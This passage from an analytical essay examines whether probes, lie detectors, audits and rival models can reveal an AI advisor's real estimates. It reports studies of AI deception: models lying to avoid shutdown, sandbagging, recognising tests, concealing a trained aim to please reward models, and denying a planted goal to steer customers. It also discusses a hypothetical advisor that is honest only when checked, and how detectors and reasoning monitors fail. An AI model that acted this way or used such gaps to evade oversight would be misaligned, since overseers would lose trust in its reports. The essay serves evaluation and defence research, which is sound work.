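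The Alignment Research Center later held a prize contest for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example in response to changes in the model's internal state. This should disadvantage a human simulator, whose answers depend only on what a person could see. But the center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state only to pick, at random, one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers would then vary without telling anyone what had really happened.

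### How to build a truth probe

Most experiments on latent knowledge use something simpler than a reporter. A probe is a small program, separate from the language model, that takes the model's activations and outputs a score. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. To build a truth probe, researchers usually take these steps:

1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
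2. They run every statement through the model and record the activations at its last word, usually in one of the later layers of the network.
3. They adjust the probe until its scores are close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
4. They test it on statements it hasn't seen, preferably about other subjects.

Researchers use activations at a statement's last word because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole statement. They choose later layers because the model probably has to represent what a statement means before it can represent whether it is true.

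The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)}}$$

Here *φ*(*x*) is the list of activations for statement *x*, *θ* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose a model had only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and *b* were zero. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 2.5 and a score of 0.92. One with activations of −0.5 and 1 would have a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements further along that direction get higher scores.

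Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested how well such probes work outside their training examples. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, whose probes are small neural networks instead of single directions, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b. They used Azaria and Mitchell's datasets of statements on subjects such as animals, chemical elements and inventions. They trained each probe on every subject except one and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements at one layer to 97% for capital cities, whose dataset overlapped with another.

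Then they added a "not" to some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers:

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column had also been trained on the original versions of the statements and on negated statements about the other subject, but they still did little better than guessing.

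A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a statement and its negation the same score, so 82% accuracy on the scientific facts would become about 18% on their negations. The actual accuracy on the negations was about 40%, between that figure and guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature other than truth that usually accompanies it in the training statements. One possibility is familiarity, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" often appear together whether or not the sentence denies the connection. A probe for familiarity would come close to detecting what people often say.

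The researchers acknowledge that more examples of negation would probably produce better probes, and their results come from one model, released in 2023. But every statement in these datasets had a settled answer, so even a probe that handled negation perfectly might be detecting what people generally accept.

Detecting false statements also wouldn't be enough to catch a misleading advisor. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive without stating anything false. If a briefing misled readers by citing only the slowest vaccine trials, a truth probe could still correctly classify every sentence as true.

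### Searching without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn human beliefs, so one response is to train it without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which relies instead on the rule that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 1. They expected few features inside a model other than truth to follow this rule.

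CCS starts by turning each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and does the same for the "no" statements. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last. Finally, it adjusts a linear probe to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores break two requirements. For each question the loss is

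$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2$$

where *p*(*x*⁺) is the score of the "yes" statement and *p*(*x*⁻) is the score of the "no" statement. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring every statement 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the pair unless one of the scores is close to zero.

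| Score of "yes" | Score of "no" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages the score for "yes" with 1 minus the score for "no". Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.85, which counts as a yes.

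Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the same datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer over the other. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that CCS missed. A probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others too, and probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%.

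They also tried to separate what a model represents from what it writes, by putting examples with wrong answers before each question. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers found similar behaviour when the examples had correct answers, so this may not be a case of latent knowledge surviving a misleading prompt. The unusual format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy more than the falsehoods did.

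The datasets covered questions such as whether a film review is positive, what topic a text is about and which ending fits a story. None of these is a contested public question. Burns and colleagues suggest that future work address questions without clear-cut answers and improve calibration.

The confidence loss makes CCS a poor fit for such questions. If the best estimate is that a tax has a 60% chance of raising the expected revenue, scores of 0.6 for that claim and 0.4 for its negation give a confidence loss of 0.16, while scores of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The loss therefore rewards certainty however weak the evidence. The Brier score, by contrast, rewards reporting the true probability.

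CCS also works only if the model can judge a statement and does so while processing it, as Burns and colleagues point out. A model probably has a view on whether cats are mammals as soon as it reads the question, but judging whether more money would have brought vaccines sooner may take hours of research and calculation. A model that has only read the question may have no estimate for a probe to find.

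### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the requirements of CCS don't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether most voters would answer yes, a probe could score the "yes" statement 1 and the "no" statement 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two scores always add up to 1 and one is always 0, so the loss is zero. A probe for popular opinion can therefore satisfy CCS just as well as a probe for truth.

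The proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a probe, so the researchers ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, prompts containing film reviews, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. CCS and the other methods that used no labels did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

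Next they inserted an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself. Alice resembles Goldman's guru, whose followers add no evidence to what he says. The researchers caution that the probes may have learned only whether the word Alice used matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than detecting her belief.

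Another experiment made Alice's opinion harder to spot. The model had to identify the topic of a text after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. She got those wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer about companies, while CCS remained fairly accurate on other topics. Anyone who had checked those probes only on the other topics would have thought they worked. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so two teams following the same procedure could have reached opposite answers about companies. Other methods were more accurate here, although the activations they used also showed signs of Alice's influence.

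CCS appears to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Burns and colleagues also tested principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. It scored 70.1%, only about a point below CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes CCS as assuming that, once researchers have removed the difference between the "yes" and "no" endings, the next most prominent feature is knowledge, which it may not be. Farquhar and colleagues note that Levinstein and Herrmann had also found that CCS sometimes picks up features unrelated to truth.

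### When an internal state counts as a belief

A highly accurate probe has found something that correlates with truth in the test questions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what more it would take to call this a belief. They defend the question against sceptics who think it makes no sense because a language model only predicts the next word. A system's goal, they reply, doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some areas because doing so helps. Predicting text might likewise lead a model to track the truth, though they consider this an open empirical question.

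Economists can encourage people to report their real probabilities by paying them according to the Brier score. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers have an advantage with models, because they can record every activation, change it and see how the output changes.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They set them out for beliefs, but each can also be applied to a representation of what is widely believed:

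| Condition | Rough meaning | Could a representation of popular belief meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is usually right | Yes, on settled facts |
| Coherence | It follows logic, for example when a claim is negated | Largely, if the beliefs are coherent |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Yes |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | Yes, since what people write depends on what they believe |

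The probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment did fairly well on accuracy and badly on coherence. To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers need to intervene on the model. They could shift its activations along the probe's direction and see whether it then writes as if the statement were false. If the output stays the same, the model doesn't use the information in that way.

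These conditions can rule out many bad probes, but they help much less in distinguishing truth from popular belief. Only the accuracy condition could do that, and only on questions where most people are wrong and the researchers know the right answer.

### Words that a model is ready to use

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) and the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that looks for any concept a model is ready to put into words, whereas a truth probe looks for one chosen property. The researchers compare these concepts to the thoughts a person can report and reason with, rather than to the far larger amount of processing that happens unconsciously.

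Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would typically affect what the model writes then or later. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In the formula, *h* with the subscripts *ℓ* and *t* is the activations at layer *ℓ* and word *t*. The other *h* is the activations in the final layer, at the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much the final activations change when the earlier ones change slightly. Averaging filters out effects specific to one prompt. To examine a new text, the researchers apply *J* to the model's activations on it and use the model's last step to convert the result into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are those the activations make the model more likely to write.

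When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count, but the lens also showed the words "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in a program or recognised a protein's function from its sequence. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

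The paper gives evidence that the model uses the representations the lens identified, which a probe that only reads activations can't provide. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out. The representations therefore probably contribute to that reasoning.

A list of words doesn't show whether the model accepts a disputed claim, though. If a model considered whether more money would bring vaccines sooner, the lens might show "factory", "delay" and "billion". These words could belong to the model's own estimate, to a party's argument it was about to describe, or to an objection it was considering. They don't form a claim, let alone give a probability. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. It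 doesn't identify most of what the model represents.

The lens could also pick up what training has taught the model to say. After the later stages of training, the representations take on the point of view of the Assistant, the character that users talk to, and include that character's reactions to a message while the model is still reading it. If training taught the Assistant to repeat the consensus, the lens might show the consensus too. The word "fictional" did appear when the model played a character other than Claude, which suggests that the model represents a difference between voicing someone else's views and speaking as itself. That difference could help researchers set aside opinions like Alice's, but the Assistant's own view can also be mistaken.

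These examples concern matters people can check, such as a bug or the function of a protein. They are good reason to think the lens can find information a model hasn't stated, but weaker evidence about what it would find on a contested policy question.

### True or only widely believed

Shulman's proposal needs a method that finds the right answer when most people have the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues came close to testing this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under their standard prompt, probes trained without labels did poorly on Chinchilla. They did better when the prompt first described a professor who takes questions literally and avoids common myths, or just gave similar instructions. The researchers argue that this added text shouldn't have mattered if the probes were detecting the model's knowledge. The effect was less systematic in other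 models.

Such sensitivity would cause trouble in a political dispute, because each party could pick the wording that gave it the answer it wanted. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests that researchers facing this kind of problem can register their plans in advance, or examine the spread of results across all the choices they could have made in the analysis. For probes, examining the spread would mean publishing the scores for every reasonable wording, layer and set of starting values, so that readers could see whether the answer depended on those choices. But if every version had picked up what most people believe instead of what the model takes to be true, the scores would agree and still be wrong.

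According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, and that researchers could therefore list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because they expect a model that predicts internet text to have features for the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

A long list might be manageable by itself. If it contained 1,000 features, and each question with a known answer ruled out half of those remaining, ten questions would reduce it to about one. But no number of such questions can rule out a feature that matches the truth on everything people can check, so they can't separate a representation of what is true from one of what well-informed people would conclude.

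Shulman might reply that these experiments used the wrong kind of model. The probe studies used models released by 2023, most of which had learned mainly by predicting text, a task where it helps to represent what writers believe. He has in mind a model trained to predict events, which should benefit more from representing what is actually happening. This is a good reason to expect a clearer signal, but such a model would still benefit from representing popular beliefs, because elections and markets depend on them. The AI in the diamond example also learned to predict accurately, and that did nothing to ensure that its reporter would be a direct translator.

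Researchers could at least test whether a probe detects more than current opinion. They would need settled disputes in which most people had been wrong, and a model whose training ended before the answer was known but whose forecasts differed from popular belief. For example, a model trained on text up to spring 2020 might have given a vaccine a good chance of approval by December, while most commentators expected it to take years. A probe that gave a high score to "a vaccine will take at least four years" would be following the commentators, while a low score would mean it was following the model's own forecast. Disputes in which the model shared the popular error would not help, because a probe that followed opinion and one that followed the model's forecast would give the same answer.

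None of the probe experiments described here included such a test, so they do not show that either probes trained on labels or CCS can separate "true" from "widely believed". A probe that passed would be an advance, because it could contradict today's majority when the majority was wrong. But it might still be detecting what informed people would believe after seeing the evidence. For an approval date this makes no difference, because informed people accept the date once they see it. But if economists would still be wrong about the effect of more money after years of study, the probe could be wrong in the same way.

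## Detecting an advisor that is honest only when it can be checked

Reading a model's own estimate would matter most if the model sometimes hid it. An AI advisor might answer truthfully whenever someone could catch it lying and slant its answers the rest of the time. For example, it might forecast vaccine approval dates as well as it can, because people can later check those forecasts. But when a minister asks whether more money would bring doses sooner, it might give the answer that serves some other aim. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises this worry about AI systems that seek power. Ordinary training could have the same effect if, as described earlier, it rewards accuracy on checkable questions and persuasiveness on the rest.

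### Two advisors with the same record

Compare this selective advisor with an honest one of equal skill. On every checkable question they give the same answer, so any record is as likely to come from one as from the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{selective})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{honest})} = 1$$

By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the advisor was selective should still think so after 300 or a million perfect answers. A longer record only measures the advisor's skill more precisely, and skill doesn't imply honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

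The ratio is exactly 1 only if the advisor never misjudges which questions people can check. Suppose it mistakes 1% of checkable questions for uncheckable ones and gives a recognisably slanted answer each time, which an honest advisor would never do. By the earlier calculation for serious errors, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 checkable questions without a slanted answer. A clean record would lower the suspicion from 10% to about 0.5%. If it makes this mistake only once in 100,000 questions, the same record would barely lower the suspicion.

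Evaluators need evidence that the model can't tell checkable questions from uncheckable ones. Otherwise they need evidence from inside the network, where an advisor that deliberately slants an answer probably represents something different from what it writes.

### Recognising a test

Researchers have measured a related ability, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and after each one asked them questions about which kind it was. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the discrimination measure used earlier for forecasts, where guessing scores 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three companies' families.

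These scores depend on the method. Choosing the best questions for each model raised scores by up to 0.08. Every model also rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, so the models were partly recognising a style. And a model might not answer honestly when asked whether a transcript is a test.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking of it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's written remarks about being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are only a lower limit on how often the model recognised a test, because it can do so without writing about it. Other researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering activations linked to this awareness, which suggests that it sometimes affects what models do.

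Disguising the test wouldn't be enough for public advice, because an advisor can often tell from a question's wording whether anyone can check the answer. For example, people can check the answer to "Will the regulator approve a vaccine by December?" whether or not it is part of a test, but they can't check the answer to "How many months would another 10 billion dollars have saved?"

Evaluators would need questions that look uncheckable but have answers that only they know. For example, they could ask about the effect of a job-training programme after someone has run a randomised trial of it but before the results are public. They could mix these questions with ordinary policy questions and see whether several strong models can pick out the trial questions. If none can, an advisor's good answers to the trial questions would be evidence that its answers to the ordinary ones are good. But nobody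 runs randomised trials of national vaccine spending, so a model might recognise the trial questions by their smaller scale.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also hide what it knows by doing worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. If an advisor had a good estimate but told a minister that the evidence was unclear, the minister would have trouble distinguishing it from an advisor that didn't know.

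Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gave open models reasons to hide their abilities. In one scenario, they told a chess program that its operators would shut it down if it played too well. Every model lied in more than 76% of cases in scenarios of this kind. This shows that models will lie under strong pressure, but not how often they would lie without being given a motive.

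### How well lie detectors work

In this research, a lie is a statement that the model treats as false. In an encouraging early result, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported that probes trained on a model's activations under instructions to be honest or to deceive caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the method at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the released code set the alarm threshold using scores for individual words instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the share of lies caught in a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

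They then compared lies told under instruction with lies learned in training. For the first kind, 31 open models received instructions or incentives to give false answers to trivia questions they could answer. For the second, they trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or aim and deny it. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her words into French, but says it doesn't know her gender. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

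| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were evident in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

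In Anthropic's 2025 comparison of honesty techniques, Wang and colleagues did not let any technique use labelled examples from the settings where they tested it. The same restriction applies to uncheckable questions, since nobody can label the answers. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the user asked neutrally, but wrongly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. Across five settings, models were honest 27% of the time on average. Extra training on honesty raised this to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%.

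Detection improved less. Asking a model whether its own statements were true gave a discrimination score of 0.82, and the best method reached 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simple methods.

Detectors also tend to learn to recognize particular kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to detect their own lies. The detection score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training, but was about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and recommends matching each probe to the kind of deception expected. This is difficult for a public advisor because nobody has a collection of policy estimates that a model is known to have slanted.

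### The same denial, true or false

The strongest positive results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 163,016 conversations in which the text shows whether the model's last statement is false, and trained probes on 152,980 of them. Their more elaborate probes combine activations from several layers and many words. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that a reader couldn't identify from the text.

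In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal; one was lying and the other was telling the truth. Even without the models' written reasoning, a probe separated the two sets of denials with a score of 0.995. A track record can't separate them, because it contains only what the models wrote.

The new probes had discrimination scores between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models with hidden goals, but only 0.63 on one trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers present evidence that this model may not believe it has the goal. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose best probes had a median score of 0.75. The new probes therefore seem to be a real advance, although the two studies selected their test cases differently. Measuring how likely the model was to admit the lie when asked is much simpler and worked as well as the new probes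 overall.

Another of their tests is closer to a public question. Marks and Nanda (2026) and their co-authors had studied open models from Chinese developers that often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so the models seem to know the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 questions on such subjects. Every type of probe they tested scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the researchers kept only answers that an AI judge rated as clearly false or fully truthful, which left out half-truths, and these are probably more common in political advice.

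A further experiment shows how a good detector could miss a selective advisor. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users on the free plan. A probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the same denials made to free users who asked about the same goal.

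The researchers suggest that with free users the model plays a character that doesn't believe it has the goal. A selective advisor might likewise show no sign of deception when answering checkable questions, so evaluators would have to run the detector on the uncheckable ones.

### Are the test cases really lies?

Measuring how well a deception detector works requires correctly labelled examples of lies and honest answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples for strategic deception, which means deliberately trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

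Some apparent deception may be only a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a similar habit. A detector that recognises such habits might miss a plan to mislead, and vice versa.

Role-play causes another problem, because a model that says something false while playing a character isn't necessarily lying, just as an actor on stage isn't lying to the audience. In one honesty test, the model plays a guard who has to tell the President whether a secret facility is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, its answer was often an AI safety researcher.

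Instructions may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was hard to talk out of that claim. If it had come to believe the instruction, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

Labelling problems affect the newer studies too. When Hopkins and colleagues had a second AI check their labels, about a quarter of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues point to a circularity as well, because showing that a test case is a lie requires establishing what the model believes, which already amounts to lie detection. The tests therefore contain only lies that some existing method can catch.

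*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds a related problem in training probes. If the training examples all come from situations where a model is supposed to tell the truth and does, the true answer is always the answer the situation calls for, so training a probe to detect one is the same as training it to detect the other. The two answers differ when the situation calls for a lie. There, a probe that scores 0.37 at detecting truth, worse than guessing, scores 0.63 at detecting the answer called for. Checkable questions have the same weakness as a test of honesty, because an honest answer to them is the same as an answer that avoids being caught.

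Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that any detector works on strategic deception, though they don't claim that detectors will fail on it. This is a serious gap for an advisor that rival parties are supposed to accept, because neither side has a reason to trust the detector's accuracy without evidence.

### When one answer in a thousand is a lie

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose that it catches 95% of lies, wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and examines 100,000 answers, of which one in a thousand is a lie:

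| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if a share *b* of answers are lies and the detector flags a share *t* of lies and a share *f* of honest answers, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If one answer in ten were a lie, 91% of alarms would be correct. If only one in a thousand were a lie, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be correct.

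On checkable questions, investigators could look into all 1,094 alarms and find most of the 95 lies. On uncheckable questions, they would have no independent answer to compare with the advisor's, and each party could cite the alarms on answers it disliked.

In this example, only about one in 20,000 unflagged answers is a lie. But this depends on the detector catching 95% of the lies that matter. If it caught 2%, as the Bird Labs probe did with free users, about one unflagged answer in a thousand would be a lie, the same rate as without the detector.

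Detectors may be more useful for judging an advisor than for judging a single answer. If a selective advisor slanted a tenth of its uncheckable answers, the detector in the example would flag about 21 of every 200, compared with two for an honest advisor. That difference would be easy to see, but evaluators would have to know the false-alarm rate on uncheckable questions, which they can measure only on answers they know to be honest.

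### Searching for a planted aim

In an auditing exercise, one team trains a hidden aim or flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it. Because the organisers know what was hidden, they can measure how often a method finds it.

Marks and colleagues created a well-known model of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Wang and colleagues describe how they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. One document said that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this. It also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

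In Wang and colleagues' comparison, this model was the hardest of the five to make honest. It revealed its aim 10% of the time with prompting and 36% after honesty training.

Later exercises use more kinds of hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) asks auditors to find models that deliberately underperform. The team that prepares the models can include harmless ones designed to look suspicious, so auditors can't succeed by accusing every model. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), contains models with 14 hidden behaviours, and all the models were trained not to confess. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite AuditBench as a case where methods that read a model's internals did not help an AI auditor.

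The share of planted aims that auditors find determines how much a clean audit should reassure people. Suppose auditors find 80% of planted aims and never accuse a harmless model. If people thought before the audit that there was a 10% chance an advisor had a hidden aim, a clean result should lower that to about 2%. If auditors find only 20% of planted aims, a clean result should lower it only to about 8%.

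Both figures apply to real hidden aims only if those are as easy to find as planted ones. Real aims might arise differently and leave different traces. A better exercise for public advisors would be to plant a political slant that affects only their answers to uncheckable questions, then test whether auditors from both parties can find it.

### How far written reasoning can be monitored

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader might see an advisor reach one estimate and then decide to report another. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider such evidence sound for current models, because the most sophisticated known cases of AI deception still relied on written reasoning.

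Hollinsworth and colleagues report that training has accidentally put pressure on models' reasoning in numerous cases. They cite Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's May 2026 investigation into the consequences of accidentally grading written reasoning during reinforcement learning. Such pressure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, whether or not that reasoning leads to its answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite research showing that models are becoming more capable without writing out their reasoning.

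Monitoring a model's written reasoning can still be of some use. Cooney and colleagues warn that it may become harder if models get better at controlling what they write, but the title of one 2026 paper they cite, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, suggests that models still find this difficult. The developer of a public advisor could disclose whether training ever rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, so that others could judge how much weight to give it. Even without such rewards or penalties, the reasoning can leave out what produced the answer. In the backtests described earlier, models wrote as if they knew nothing after a certain date, but their accuracy reflected later events.

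### Bias without a lie

An advisor can mislead people even if nothing it represents internally contradicts its answer. Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star. The researchers suggest that the part of the computation that wrote the explanation may have had no information about the star's effect, but they did not examine the models' internals to test this. If it had no such information, the model wasn't hiding anything, and training it to confess couldn't help.

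Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in lending. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while another program penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned this, or it may have learned to use harsher words for some applicants without any plan.

A public advisor that underestimated the benefit of vaccine spending could do so for any of these reasons:

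| Reason | What the model represents | Would a lie detector help? | Another way to find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deliberately slants the answer | A larger benefit than it reports | Possibly | An audit for hidden aims |
| It reacts to an irrelevant cue, such as which party proposed the spending | Perhaps nothing about the cue's effect | Probably not | Ask again with the cue changed |
| It wrongly believes that trials are always slow | The same small benefit that it reports | No | Compare its beliefs with outcomes or new evidence |

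Evaluators can test the advisor by changing the cue even on questions whose answers can't be checked, because they need to know only that the cue shouldn't affect the answer. They have to think of the right cue, though, and the advisor's explanation may not mention it. A sincere mistake is harder to find, especially when no outcome will ever contradict it.

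## Whether rival builders and outside auditors reach the same answer

A lie detector would miss an AI advisor's sincere mistake, but a rival team with its own AI system might catch it, provided that system didn't make the same mistake. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines an American conservative who distrusts vaccines asking about them on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He expects an honest Grok to give the same answer as its competitors, and to add that refusing vaccines was disproportionately killing conservative voters.

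Agreement between rivals could show that nobody rigged the answer. If the left and the right each build a system, and both systems conclude that early spending would have brought vaccines sooner, neither side is likely to have planted that conclusion. It is much harder to show that the answer is true, because two systems built by honest teams can learn the same mistake from the same text.

A team should repeat a rival's method exactly to check that the rival did what it claimed, but use a different method to find out whether the original one is misleading. Shulman's plan has both sides use the same interpretability methods, so a flaw in those methods would mislead both.

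Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because when two systems contradict each other on a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, whoever built them.

### Counting models that share mistakes

Goldman's guru, whose followers add nothing to his word, is an extreme case. For partial dependence, the formula used earlier for clustered questions gives an effective number of sources. Suppose *n* models each estimate how many months an extra 10 billion dollars would have saved. Their errors all have the same variance *σ*², a measure of spread, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*. The error of their average then has a variance of

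$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent errors, *ρ* is zero and the variance is *σ*²/*n*. The average of *n* correlated models is therefore only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five models with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. A hundred such models would count as 1.66, and no number of them could exceed 1/*ρ*, or 1.67. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 would raise the value of the original five to about 2.3, so one system built in a really different way can be worth more than dozens of similar ones.

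The formula leaves out any error that all the models make on every question. If each model always overestimates the time saved by two months, their average is also two months too high.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. These are agreement rates, not correlations, so they can't go into the formula.

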